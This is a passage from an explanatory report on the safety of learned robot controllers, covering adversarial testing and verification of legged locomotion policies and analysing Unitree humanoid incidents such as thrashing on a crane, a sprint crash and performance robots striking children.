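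Training against an adversary can also help with ordinary disturbances. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) tested a biped by adding random noise to its velocity commands. At the highest noise level, the policy trained without an adversary succeeded only 12% of the time, and adversarial training improved this significantly. The objection is therefore a good reason not to read an adversary's success rate as a fall rate, but the weaknesses the adversary finds still deserve attention.

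### Retraining on the failures

Shi and colleagues then continued training Miki's controller in simulation, using the adversary's attacks instead of the usual random disturbances 5% of the time. They kept this share small because a robot that meets too many attacks learns to walk too cautiously. A newly trained adversary could not make the retrained robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real ANYmal also withstood the new attacks while an operator applied extra pushes.

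The retrained controller kept the robot balanced on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost balance. On four types of terrain, retraining had little effect on average joint torque, which changed by less than 2 newton-metres, or on average speed error, which changed by less than 0.01 metres per second.

However, such a repair can be incomplete, as an experiment with the simpler policy shows. Shi and colleagues allowed the first adversary to push toward only one side and retrained the robot against it. They then let a new adversary push toward both sides, and it made the robot fall by pushing toward the side that the first could not. An engineer would expect this weakness because it mirrors a known one, but less obvious weaknesses could survive retraining in the same way. Each adversary tends to settle on one strategy, and the team says that nothing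 guarantees their method will find every weakness.

Later work has searched for failures in other ways. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains humanoids against an adversary that also learns when to attack, so that it disturbs the robot only at critical moments. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares several attack methods on a simulated ANYmal.

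### Falsification and verification

Let $X$ be a defined set of starting states and disturbances, such as every orientation error up to 5° on a flat floor. Falsification means searching $X$ for one member that makes the robot fall, while verification means proving that no such member exists.

A property can't be both verified and falsified. The adversary had already made the original controller fail under 3° errors together with bad commands, so no one could have verified that it withstands them. But when falsification fails, as it did after retraining, the property may be true or the search may have been too weak.

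A claimed failure is also much easier to check than a claimed proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which programs decide whether a network has a given property. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two programs disagree, the organisers run the network on the supposed counterexample.

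To prove that a property holds, a verifier computes bounds on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. Take a tiny network with the output $y = \max(0,x) - x/2$, where $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and suppose $y$ must stay below 1.2:

1. Over the whole range, the first term is at most 1 and the second adds at most 0.5. The bound is 1.5, which is too high to prove anything.
2. The verifier splits the range at zero. For negative $x$, the first term is zero and the bound is 0.5. For positive $x$, the second term can only reduce the output, so the bound is 1.
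3. Both bounds are below 1.2, so the property holds for every $x$ in the range, including all the values that nobody tried.

The true maximum is 0.5, so even the second set of bounds was loose. This method is called branch and bound. Practical verifiers use much tighter bounds, but they also split a problem until every piece passes or one contains a counterexample.

A robot adds a feedback loop, because its network's output moves the body, which changes the network's next input. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) computes a set containing every state the system could reach after one step, then another set for the next step, and so on. If no set includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for that number of steps. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the unsafe states in it may be ones the real system never reaches. Including unreachable states in one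 set also makes the next set looser.

### Why walking is so hard to verify

A foot above the ground feels no force from it, and a foot on the ground can push but not pull. If $d$ is the gap under the foot and $f$ the upward force on it, then

$$d \ge 0, \qquad f \ge 0, \qquad d\,f = 0$$

The equations of motion change abruptly whenever a foot lands or lifts off. Each foot can be in the air, gripping or sliding, which gives 81 combinations for four feet. If an enclosure contains states with a foot on the ground and states with that foot in the air, the proof has to follow both cases, and each may split again at the next step. The knees and body can touch the ground too. Hwangbo and colleagues represented ANYmal with 41 collision shapes and note that engineers cannot specify its contact points in advance.

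The number of dimensions is another obstacle. It takes 36 numbers to describe the mechanical state of a quadruped with twelve joints: six for the position and orientation of the body, twelve for the joint angles, and a speed for each of these 18. If a verifier divided every dimension into ten parts, a pendulum with two dimensions would have 100 boxes and the quadruped would have $10^{36}$. Good verifiers split only where they need to, but the number of boxes still grows severely with the number of dimensions. Miki's policy also takes in 341 numbers at each step and has an internal memory, which a proof would have to include in the state.

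Finally, any proof would depend on a model of the ground. Ha and colleagues explain that some simulators treat contact as a spring and damper, which can let a foot sink unrealistically far into the floor, while newer ones treat both foot and floor as rigid. A proof for one model may not hold for the other, let alone for mud. The blind ANYmal policy walked well on mud after training only on rigid ground, but a proof based on its training environment would not have covered mud.

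*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists similar difficulties for learned systems in general: verification scales poorly, tools can express only some properties, and a correct and useful model of the environment is hard to produce.

### What researchers had proved by 2026

Network size is not the main obstacle. Ladner and colleagues' competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while a typical walking policy has 10 million or fewer. But the properties to check for that classifier involved changes to the pixels of chosen images, with no body or ground to model. The competition's benchmark on safety certificates for control systems used networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

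For complete control loops, some of the strongest results concern stability. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train a controller together with a second network $V$, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The verifier then has to prove that

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

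for every state in a region around the target. If $\kappa$ is 0.01, $V$ shrinks by at least 1% per step, so the system must settle at the target. The proof considers only one step at a time, which avoids the growing enclosures.

| System | Dimensions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Stability proved in about 2 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Stability proved in 2.7 seconds |
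| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Stability proved in 49 seconds |
| The same drone with an estimated state | 8 | Stability proved in 0.8 hours |
| Attitude control benchmark | 6 | Safety proved for 30 steps |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | No proof from any of the six tools compared |

The first four results are from Shi, Li and colleagues, and the last two are from Akinwande and colleagues. The verifier examined 154 million subregions for the six-dimensional drone and 2.7 billion for the eight-dimensional one, but the proofs covered only about 1% and 0.1%, respectively, of the volume of states under consideration. Akinwande and colleagues' own tool proved six of the eight benchmark properties that hold, all for systems with at most six dimensions, and none of the benchmark systems has legs.

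*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) puts the limit somewhat higher, saying that exactly verified stability functions of this kind reach systems with six to twelve dimensions. Claims near the top of that range need careful reading because researchers often estimate a stable region without proving it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) estimates such a region for a 12-dimensional drone but relies mostly on empirical checks even for its six-dimensional systems. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) tests a drone controller from a million random starting states and accurately calls the result "strong empirical support".

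The verified system most similar to a walking robot may be the two-wheeled balancing machine in *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025). Like a biped, it falls without active control, and researchers found a stability certificate for a limited region around its upright position. But its wheels normally stay on the floor, and it has a single upright state to return to. A walking robot repeats a cycle of steps, so a proof would have to show that it returns to that cycle after a disturbance, accounting for every change of contact with the ground.

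Engineers could probably verify a narrower property of a walking policy, such as that an orientation error of 3° never changes a joint target by more than a set amount near a chosen posture. This check involves only the network, so it needs no model of the ground. It could expose a policy that overreacts to small errors, but it would not show that the robot would not fall.

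## Unitree H1: a balance policy run with the feet off the ground

In the ANYmal experiments, it took well-timed disturbances to make a robot fall. In July 2025 Cix Liv of REK, an American robot-fighting company, posted a video of a robot losing control much more violently. Liv said this happened simply because someone started a policy while the robot hung from a crane. A similar video from a factory had spread two months earlier. Neither REK nor the robots' maker, the Chinese company Unitree, appears to have published an investigation, so the available information is footage, one sentence from an operator and a lot of speculation.

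### The factory video of May 2025

The first video shows two men next to what is probably an H1, a humanoid that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs 47 kilograms. Its joints can produce up to 360 newton-metres of torque, according to New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* The robot hangs from a frame by a cable, as is common in tests. After a few seconds it starts flailing, and the men dodge its limbs.

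Reports differ on what happened next. TechSpot describes the robot walking forward as it flailed, until a worker grabbed the harness. Boing Boing (2025) reports that a worker pulled the crane back and that the robot stopped moving once it was in the air. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, a worker repositioned the frame, which had slipped, and switched the robot off. Nobody was hurt.

The best-known explanation is that the cable disrupted the robot's balance controller. New Atlas traced this idea to a YouTube channel and presented it only as a possibility, alongside a program that did not run as intended. heise online considered a coding error likely. But Knutsson, in *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic*, presented the cable as the root cause, citing unnamed engineers and experts. None of these reports cites a log from the robot or identifies the controller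 that was running, so it isn't clear that a learned policy was involved.

The cable explanation is physically plausible. A standing robot of 47 kilograms presses on the floor with about 460 newtons. If its toes reach 10 centimetres in front of its ankles, it can resist a forward tipping moment of at most $460 \times 0.1 = 46$ newton-metres without taking a step. A cable attached 1.7 metres up exceeds that with a horizontal pull of only 27 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3-kilogram bag. The robot then has to step, and the cable may keep pulling wherever the robot steps. The pushes in simulated training are usually brief, so a policy may never have been trained on a sustained pull.

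### The REK video of July 2025

In the second video, a humanoid that REK calls DeREK hangs from a crane and thrashes its arms and legs until the crane collapses. Liv asks what the others had run. Futurism quotes Liv's later technical explanation: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Futurism could not rule out a publicity stunt, since Liv had asked people to make the video go viral to pay for repairs. The robot could still walk afterwards.

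Reports also disagree about the robot's model. Futurism writes that it appears to be a G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) calls it an H1, as do Dynamic Business and Fox News. The H1 seems more likely, partly because Fox News describes a full-sized robot. But none of these reports quotes REK on the model, and Fox News also places the scene in a Chinese factory and gets the robot's name wrong.

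Liv's explanation is much better supported than the cable theory because Liv was there. "Full body policy" also suggests a learned controller, although Liv did not say who trained it or how. The explanation may not apply to the factory video. If that robot was walking forward, its feet were on the ground. And if missing ground contact had caused the thrashing, lifting the robot should not have stopped it. Perhaps someone cut the power at about the same time as it was lifted.

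### How a balance policy could thrash in the air

On the ground, a leaning robot pushes against the floor, and the floor's reaction turns its body back toward upright. In the air it has nothing to push against. Dynamic Business infers from Liv's remark that the balance system entered a feedback loop, which might go like this:

1. The robot hangs at a slight tilt. Its inertial sensor measures the tilt correctly but gives the same reading of gravity as it would if the robot were standing. (In free fall the accelerometer would read close to zero, so the popular explanation that the robot "thinks it is falling" is not literally right.)
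2. The policy sets joint targets that would correct the tilt if the feet were on the floor. Some of these targets are too far away for a loaded leg to reach.
3. The leg carries no load, so it swings rapidly toward the target.
4. The tilt persists, or changes because the swinging legs rock the body on its cable. Many policies receive their own previous action as an input, so a correction that fails can lead to a larger one.
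5. The targets grow, or jump from one side to the other, until the motors reach their torque limits.

The policy may have no direct way to detect the missing floor. Menlo, a robotics developer, describes a training setup in which only the critic receives data on foot height and ground contact. The policy has to infer contact, which it learned to do in a simulator where a robot probably never hung from a crane. Hanging is therefore out-of-distribution, even though each sensor reading may look normal by itself.

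An example with illustrative numbers shows how the torque could build up under the joint control law. Suppose a hip has $k_p = 200$ newton-metres per radian, $k_d = 5$ newton-metre-seconds per radian and a motor limit of 200 newton-metres. A simple rule replaces the neural network and moves the hip's target by a tenth of the measured tilt 50 times a second. The body starts 0.1 radians (6 degrees) from upright.

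If the robot is standing and each correction removes a tenth of the remaining tilt, the target moves by a total of

$$0.1 \times (0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + \dots) = 0.1 \text{ radians}$$

With the joint nearly still, that requests a torque of $200 \times 0.1 = 20$ newton-metres. If the robot is hanging, the tilt stays at 0.1 and the target moves 0.01 radians at every decision, so after two seconds it has moved one radian. If something held the leg in its original position, the requested torque would be 200 newton-metres, the motor's limit.

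A free leg would follow the target, though, so a slowly growing target would raise the leg without much force. The leg would thrash only if the target changed suddenly. Suppose the body rocks the other way and the target jumps from 1 radian on one side to 1 radian on the other. A neural network can produce such a jump, although this simple rule can't. The control law calls for $200 \times 2 = 400$ newton-metres, and the motor delivers its maximum of 200. If the leg has a moment of inertia of 2 kilogram-square-metres, it accelerates at 100 radians per second squared. After a tenth of a second it is turning at 10 radians a second, and a foot 0.8 metres from the hip is moving at 8 metres a second.

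### What would have stopped it

If Liv's account is right, the most direct remedy is to prevent the policy from starting until the feet carry most of the robot's weight. A threshold of 80% of an H1's weight is about 370 newtons. This rule takes only a line or two of ordinary code outside the network, so an engineer could verify that the software never starts the policy while the measured force is below the threshold. That guarantee would still depend on the force measurement being accurate. A constraint during training would probably not have helped, since it only shapes behaviour in the states that the simulator includes.

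The condition rarely interferes with normal use, but it complicates tests on suspended robots. Engineers would have to lower the robot onto its feet under a simpler controller, then let the policy take over. Hu's team deliberately supported ToddlerBot with ropes while it learned. A laboratory doing the same may need an override, which someone could leave on. In the factory episode, a robot on its feet with a slack cable would have passed the check.

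A start-up condition also does nothing if someone lifts the robot later. The software could keep checking and stop the policy when both feet have been off the ground for half a second. An ordinary run would not trigger this rule, because a body that rises 10 centimetres is in the air for only 0.29 seconds. However, a big jump would trigger it. The winning standing jump at the 2026 robot games in Beijing was 3.40 metres, according to *人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online. A body that rises that far is in the air for about 1.7 seconds. Half a second is also long enough for the leg in the example to hit someone.

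Limits on joint speed and on how fast commands may change act sooner. If the target can move by at most 0.05 radians per decision, the jump of 2 radians takes 0.8 seconds instead of a fiftieth of a second. The robot would still wave its legs about, but much more slowly. These limits also make the robot worse at balancing. A robot that trips may need to swing a leg 0.8 radians forward in 0.2 seconds, and under this limit the target alone takes 0.32 seconds to move that far. Engineers could use strict limits during start-up and relax them once the robot is walking, but the strict limits would then no longer protect people if the robot is lifted.

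A monitor for out-of-distribution states is more general, because its designers don't have to anticipate specific situations such as hanging from a crane. The simplest kind checks whether each sensor reading lies within the range seen in training, but a hanging robot could pass that test. A better monitor would predict how the body should respond to each command and compare the prediction with what happens. In the example, ten corrections over a fifth of a second should reduce the tilt from 0.1 to 0.035 radians. If the tilt is still 0.1 radians after that, something is wrong.

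But "something" could also be a slippery floor or a person leaning on the robot, and then the policy may be the robot's best chance of staying upright. Even a monitor that is wrong only once in a million checks gives a false alarm about every five and a half hours if it runs 50 times a second. The learned danger predictor that Yang's team tried on the A1 was wrong far more often. The engineer also has to decide what an alarm should do. Freezing the joints is fairly safe for a robot on a sturdy crane but may topple one that is walking.

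An emergency stop within reach would have shortened both episodes, but it has to be outside the range of the robot's limbs because the leg in the example reaches full speed before a person can react. heise online reported that a worker had to approach the flailing robot to get it under control. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction*, the robot also knocked over the computer controlling it, which would make that computer a poor place for a stop button. Cutting the power is a good response while a harness holds the robot, but is itself hazardous if the robot is unsupported.

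### The Beijing crash of August 2026

In August 2026, shortly before the second World Humanoid Robot Games, a humanoid crashed during a practice run in Beijing. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, describes it running at full speed well past the finish line, hitting a cushioned wall, stumbling backward and falling in a shower of sparks from its hip. Landymore could not independently confirm that the video of the crash was authentic, but footage from several angles suggests that it was.

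Even the basic facts are uncertain. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) reports in *运动会名场面！一机器人高速过弯刹不住撞上配电箱* that the robot failed to brake at a bend and hit a padded electrical distribution box. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) reports that it veered off course, and identifies it as an H1 without giving a source. Landymore treats a collision between Unitree's new "Superman" robot and an electrical box as a separate event, so some reports may have mixed up two crashes. None of these reports establishes what controller was running, whether anyone sent a stop command, or whether the robot responded to one.

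Later explanations concern the races in general. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* reports that several robots hit the safety wall at the end of the track. A developer quoted in *百米快过博尔特，难逃“翻车”名场面，机器人离满分还有多远？* (胡, 2026) said the wall was too close to the finish for the robots to slow down, although the team could bring them to a stable stop in training. 人民網日本語版 adds that hard braking would make a fast robot fall forward, so the software prioritizes balance over slowing down.

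The distances make this believable. The winner of the 100 metres for large robots took 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 metres per second. If a robot begins to brake after a delay $t$ and then slows at a steady rate $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With an illustrative delay of 0.3 seconds and deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 3.5 metres plus 22.4, or about 26 metres.

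If the practice crash had the same cause, it was a different kind of failure from the thrashing. The robot's feet were on the ground, its corrections worked, and it may have been in a familiar state until it hit the barrier. A contact check would not have triggered, and an out-of-distribution monitor might not have either. The relevant constraint is a speed limit that keeps $d$ from exceeding the clear distance ahead.

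Some robots at the games probably had the information to apply such a limit. *解码机器人赛跑* (2026), in the newspaper 新京报, describes robots that located themselves to within centimetres on a 3D map of the arena made before the race. But the wall was closer to the finish line than the robots' stopping distance, so they would have had to slow down before the line. A robot's time counted as soon as it crossed the line, and hitting the wall did not affect its ranking, so any team that added the constraint would have slowed its robot in the race.

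## Unitree G1: people struck during falls and performances

The G1, a smaller Unitree humanoid than the H1, often dances or does martial arts in front of crowds. It is about 1.3 metres tall and, according to NDTV, weighs about 35 kilograms and costs at least $13,500. Since November 2025, the press has reported at least seven cases in which a humanoid struck someone at a show, rehearsal or test in China. At least two of the robots were G1s, and two more probably were.

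| Date | Place | Injury | Robot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Science museum, Xiangyang | Kick to a 5-year-old girl's face; four milk teeth lost, three stitches | Unitree, model not given | Mother, museum and operating company |
| December 2025 (press reports) | Motion-copying test | Kick to an engineer's groin; severity disputed | G1 | Video, conflicting reports |
| February 2026 (video posted on the 18th) | Outdoor show | Bleeding nose, possible fracture | G1 | Video, post by a man who says he works for a rival firm |
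| February 2026 | Shopping plaza, Chengdu | Elderly spectator knocked over; bruising | About 1.6 m tall, model not given | Press reports |
| March 2026 (video shared on the 21st) | Shopping mall, Shaanxi | Arm to a boy's face | "Believed to be" a G1 | Video |
| March 2026 | Shopping mall, Linyi | Leg hit a boy who had crossed a cordon | Model not given | Press reports, rental company |
| 1 June 2026 | Amusement park, Urumqi | Kick to a boy's abdomen; not serious | "Likely" a G1 | Video, parents |

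### What the reports establish

The Xiangyang case is the best documented, although it became widely known only nine months later. In 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), the girl's mother describes the museum's security footage. Kindergarten children stood around the robot while a staff member steered it closer. It took two steps forward and spun with one leg raised, and its foot hit the girl, who had not moved.

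A museum official said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The official called the session a rehearsal, not a scheduled show, but the mother said the kindergarten had come specifically to watch the robot. The family asked for the operator's training records, the robot's logs and an investigation report, but received none of them. 胡 reports that the parties have since settled, so these records may never become public.

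The company that runs the museum's exhibits told the magazine 中国新闻周刊 that the robot was made by Unitree, but did not confirm the model (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). The Chengdu robot was probably not a G1, because it was about 30 centimetres too tall. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) calls the Urumqi robot a G1, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* says it was likely one. Prada's subheading says that engineers considered the robot to be functioning "as intended", but the article names no engineer.

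Unitree does not appear to have explained any of these injuries. It also did not reply to questions in October 2026, when its new H2-X humanoid lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at the company's own event, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree's launch video for the H2-X had advised users to stay at least 2 to 3 metres away, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026).

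### A robot that thrashed after falling

In the February video, a G1 loses its balance in front of a crowd, and a man who appears to be its operator tries to catch it. The robot hits the ground, thrashes its limbs and kicks the man in the nose. Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* quotes Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for Booster Robotics, another humanoid maker. Chen blames reinforcement learning policies that train the robot "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall".

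Engineers train a get-up policy in much the same way as a walking policy, except that each simulated attempt starts with the robot on the ground, in a different pose each time. A simple reward might look like this:

$$r = \frac{h}{h^*} + c_1 u - c_2\sum_j \tau_j^2 - c_3\sum_j \dot q_j^2$$

Here $h$ is the height of the head and $h^*$ is its height when the robot stands. The number $u$ ranges from $-1$ when the body is upside down to $1$ when it is upright. The last two terms penalize joint torque $\tau_j$ and joint speed $\dot q_j$.

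No reward term depends on where people are. If the simulator contains only a robot and a floor, a leg swing that would hit a crouching person earns the same reward as one through empty air, so the policy does not learn to prefer one over the other.

The discount factor also rewards a fast recovery, as it rewarded speed in the HIL-SERL arms. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step on its feet and nothing on the ground, with 50 steps a second and $\gamma = 0.99$. Getting up after $n$ steps is then worth $100 \times 0.99^n$. A violent recovery that takes one second is worth about 60.5, and a gentle one that takes three seconds is worth about 22.1. Training will therefore steer the policy towards the violent recovery unless its discounted penalties exceed those of the gentle one by more than about 38.4.

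"Whatever it takes" is too strong, because engineers normally include such penalties. But they usually set the weights to protect the motors and to get movements a real robot can reproduce, and a leg moving at a speed that is harmless to its motor can still break someone's nose.

Chen's explanation is plausible, but Chen is a self-described employee of a competitor and cites no log from the robot. It isn't clear that a get-up policy was running. The performance policy may have stayed active after the fall and sent joint targets meant for a standing robot, which would make the thrashing more like that of the H1 on its frame. Landymore notes that G1s in other videos often, but not always, thrash after a fall, which fits either explanation. The man's attempt to catch the robot may also have contributed, since a policy trained without people was probably never trained with someone pulling on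 the robot's arm.

A log of which policy was active would settle the question. Without one, repeated tests could help, because limb movements from a get-up policy should tend to raise the body, while those from a leftover dance routine should follow the routine's timing, whether or not they help the robot stand.

### Making recovery safer for people nearby

To learn to avoid hitting people, a policy would need a penalty for hitting them, a simulator that includes them, and a sensor that shows where they are. Without such a sensor, it could at best learn to move gently all the time. That would still help, because halving the speed of a leg cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter.

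A simpler measure is to keep the robot down after a fall until an operator has checked the space around it and pressed a button. Meanwhile, the software could switch the joints to damping, so that they resist motion without moving toward a target. This adds a few seconds' delay but doesn't require a better policy. Like the start-up condition for the H1, this rule is simple enough to verify. It suits robots in supervised shows much better than robots that work alone, which would stay on the floor until someone came.

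Engineers can also train a policy to control the robot as it falls, which is called protective falling. One component predicts when a fall has become unavoidable, and the falling policy then takes over. Its reward penalizes hard impacts, usually more heavily for fragile parts such as the head.

Lowering the body first makes a large difference. If a rigid, uniform rod of length $L$ topples about its foot, its top hits the ground at

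$$v = \sqrt{3gL}$$

If a 1.3-metre robot toppled like a uniform rigid rod, its top would hit the ground at 6.2 metres per second. Folding to 0.8 metres first, without picking up speed, would reduce that to 4.9 metres per second and cut the kinetic energy at the top by 38%. It would also shrink the area in which the robot can land on someone by 62%, because that area is proportional to the square of the robot's height.

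However, a policy that protects the robot doesn't necessarily protect bystanders. A falling robot that throws out an arm to protect its head may hit the person next to it. Success rates for getting up don't measure this risk either. Tiangong 3.0's policy got the robot back on its feet 34 times, but that count doesn't show how fast its limbs moved as it got up.

A protective fall might have prevented the February injury indirectly, because operators have less reason to grab a robot if they know it will fold up and stay down.

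### How a robot learns a kung fu routine

The other injuries happened while the robots were on their feet. In most of them, the robot appears to have been replaying a set movement with no information about who was in front of it. Xie, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KungfuBot*, describe one way to teach a G1 such movements. Engineers call it motion tracking, because the reward depends on how closely the robot follows a recorded motion:

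1. Software estimates a person's body movements from an ordinary video.
2. A filter discards motions that look physically impossible. It compares the person's centre of mass with the point where the feet press on the ground. The two must be close together at the start and end of the clip, and must not stay far apart for too long in between.
3. The software detects when a foot is on the ground and shifts the body vertically so that it doesn't float.
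4. An optimizer converts the movement to the G1's proportions and joint limits.
5. PPO trains a separate policy for each movement in simulation, with randomized physical properties. The finished policy then runs on the real robot without further training.

For most of the quantities it tracks, the policy earns

$$r = e^{-x/\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the tracking error and $\sigma$ sets how much error the reward tolerates. With $\sigma = 1$, reducing the error from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the reward by only 0.09. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the same improvement is worth 0.24. But a small $\sigma$ at the start would leave a clumsy policy with almost no reward to learn from. Xie and colleagues therefore start with a large $\sigma$ and lower it as the average error falls, which lets the policy learn fast movements more precisely than earlier methods did.

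The policy's inputs matter most for safety, because none of them describes anything outside the robot. At each step, the policy receives the angles and speeds of 23 joints, the body's turning rate, the direction of gravity and its own previous action. With five steps of history, that makes 375 numbers. The 376th is the phase, which rises from 0 to 1 during the movement. If a child steps into the path of a kick, no input changes in response until the foot makes contact, and the phase keeps rising after that.

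The policy also doesn't receive its position in the room or its forward speed, so it can't detect drift. If each of 100 steps is off by 2 centimetres in a random direction, the robot ends up about 20 centimetres from where it should be. If the errors all point the same way, for example because the floor slopes, it ends up 2 metres away. This could explain why some robots moved toward the audience, although bad steering by an operator would look much the same. Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China* describes the Shaanxi robot as veering toward spectators, and 中国新闻周刊 reports that the Chengdu robot left its preset path.

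### Was a learned policy running?

The robots in these performances probably used reinforcement learning, but none of the reports identifies the controller. Xie and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can produce kung fu and dance on a G1.

Witness accounts fit a motion-tracking policy. NDTV reports that the Shaanxi robot continued its routine after handlers pulled it away from the boy. In Linyi, the rental company said its robot could not promptly interrupt a performance after receiving a command. Neither detail rules out an older kind of controller that replays a movement without a neural network.

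The parents in Urumqi said that staff were controlling the robot and that it wasn't autonomous, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet. This doesn't rule out a learned policy, because an operator may choose the kick by remote control while a policy computes the joint movements.

In the December test, the G1 was copying a man's martial arts moves live when it kicked him in the groin. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* collects press reports with AI-generated summaries. One summary attributes the kick to a delay in copying, and another to a fault in measuring distance. A delay is plausible, because a person walking toward the robot at 1 metre per second gets 20 centimetres closer in a fifth of a second. But even a perfectly copied kick would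 be dangerous if the person stood within reach.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has given some indirect evidence that the robots did not react to what was in front of them. In Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026), Wang says that the company achieved fully autonomous fighting, with a model that processes live images, only in the previous one or two months. That was in November 2026, after all seven injuries. The earlier robots may have used cameras for other purposes, but their kicks and punches probably did not depend on camera images.

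### Reward, perception or barriers

If Chen is right about the get-up policy, the training objective is the best explanation for the February injury. It explains much less about the performances. The tracking reward has no term for people either, but a policy that can't detect people couldn't avoid them even if the reward heavily penalized hitting them.

A torque constraint would not have solved the problem, because the kick itself was the hazard. The robot in Urumqi may have followed its reference motion accurately, within every joint limit. Verifying the usual tracking property would only have confirmed that the foot follows the choreographed path.

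OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* reports that experts want mandatory collision avoidance for robots in public places. A robot could use a camera or laser scanner to detect when someone comes too close and pause its routine. But Zhou Di, an engineer whom 胡 interviewed, warns against relying on this because children run suddenly, people block the sensors, and avoiding obstacles in the middle of a fast movement isn't dependable. A robot on one leg also can't simply freeze. The software would have to switch to a policy that brings the foot down safely, and developers would have to train that policy from every point in the routine.

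A lack of barriers and supervision seems to explain most of the performance injuries. There were no physical barriers at the incidents in Xiangyang, Chengdu and Urumqi, according to China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). An amusement park manager told the magazine that the industry has no common standard and that each venue decides for itself on measures such as a cordon or a safety attendant. Operators don't need a licence, and one told Hu (胡) that a quick learner can pick up the controls in an hour or two.

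The two March cases show that a cordon isn't enough. The Shaanxi robot was performing inside one when its arm hit the boy. In Linyi, staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly warned people to stay back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots.

A rope cordon needs to be farther from the robot than a rigid fence that children can't climb. Suppose the robot has drifted 0.5 metres from where it should be standing, takes a 0.4-metre step and kicks with a reach of 0.7 metres. It can then hit someone 1.6 metres from its intended position. If a child crosses the rope at 2 metres per second and the operator takes a second to react, the child gets 2 metres closer before the operator does anything. A rope 3 metres away would therefore be too close, whereas a fence could stand just beyond the robot's reach.

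Zhou recommends rigid barriers for kicks and arm swings, an emergency stop within reach, and mandatory limits on torque and range of movement during shows. Many operators leave out the limits because they make the show less impressive. Limits could work well for a dance with small gestures, but a robot can't do a flying kick if its leg torque is greatly reduced. Choosing a gentler routine may therefore protect children better than constraining a violent one. The Xiangyang museum's robot now mostly dances and makes simple hand gestures, according to *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) in the newspaper 羊城晚报.

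According to 胡, Beijing's economic development zone is piloting a stricter scheme for commercial robot shows. The authorities oversee the whole process, with safety officers at each show and electronic fences at fixed venues. An electronic fence needs a reliable estimate of the robot's position. The KungfuBot policy doesn't have one, so a separate system would have to provide it.

These measures would have given the man in the February video little protection, because operators have to work within reach of the robot. Their safety depends more on how the robot falls and gets up.

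### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

The seven cases occurred in less than eight months, but the number of shows was also growing quickly, so they may not mean that each show was becoming riskier. 胡 cites an estimate that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to over 10 billion in 2026. Calculating an incident rate would require the number of hours that humanoids spent performing near people, which nobody has published.

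Sales figures are a poor substitute for operating hours. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, as 观察者网 reports, but many of these went to laboratories, and a robot counts as shipped even if it is in a warehouse and has never been switched on. Seven injuries would mean one per 14,000 hours if performing humanoids ran for a total of 100,000 hours over the period, or one per 1.4 million hours if they ran for 10 million.

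The number of injuries is also uncertain, and the number of people hit is almost certainly higher than seven. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor rely mainly on press reports, and the press favours dramatic videos. A former rental operator told 胡 that colleagues' robots had bumped into children at shows, but such minor knocks rarely become news.

Database entries can also mislead about causes. The AI-generated text of OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* attributes the Xiangyang kick to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum blamed the operator. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, records that nobody had established the cause of the Urumqi incident. These databases are useful for finding cases, but counting their entries by cause would partly measure how journalists and software described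 the incidents.

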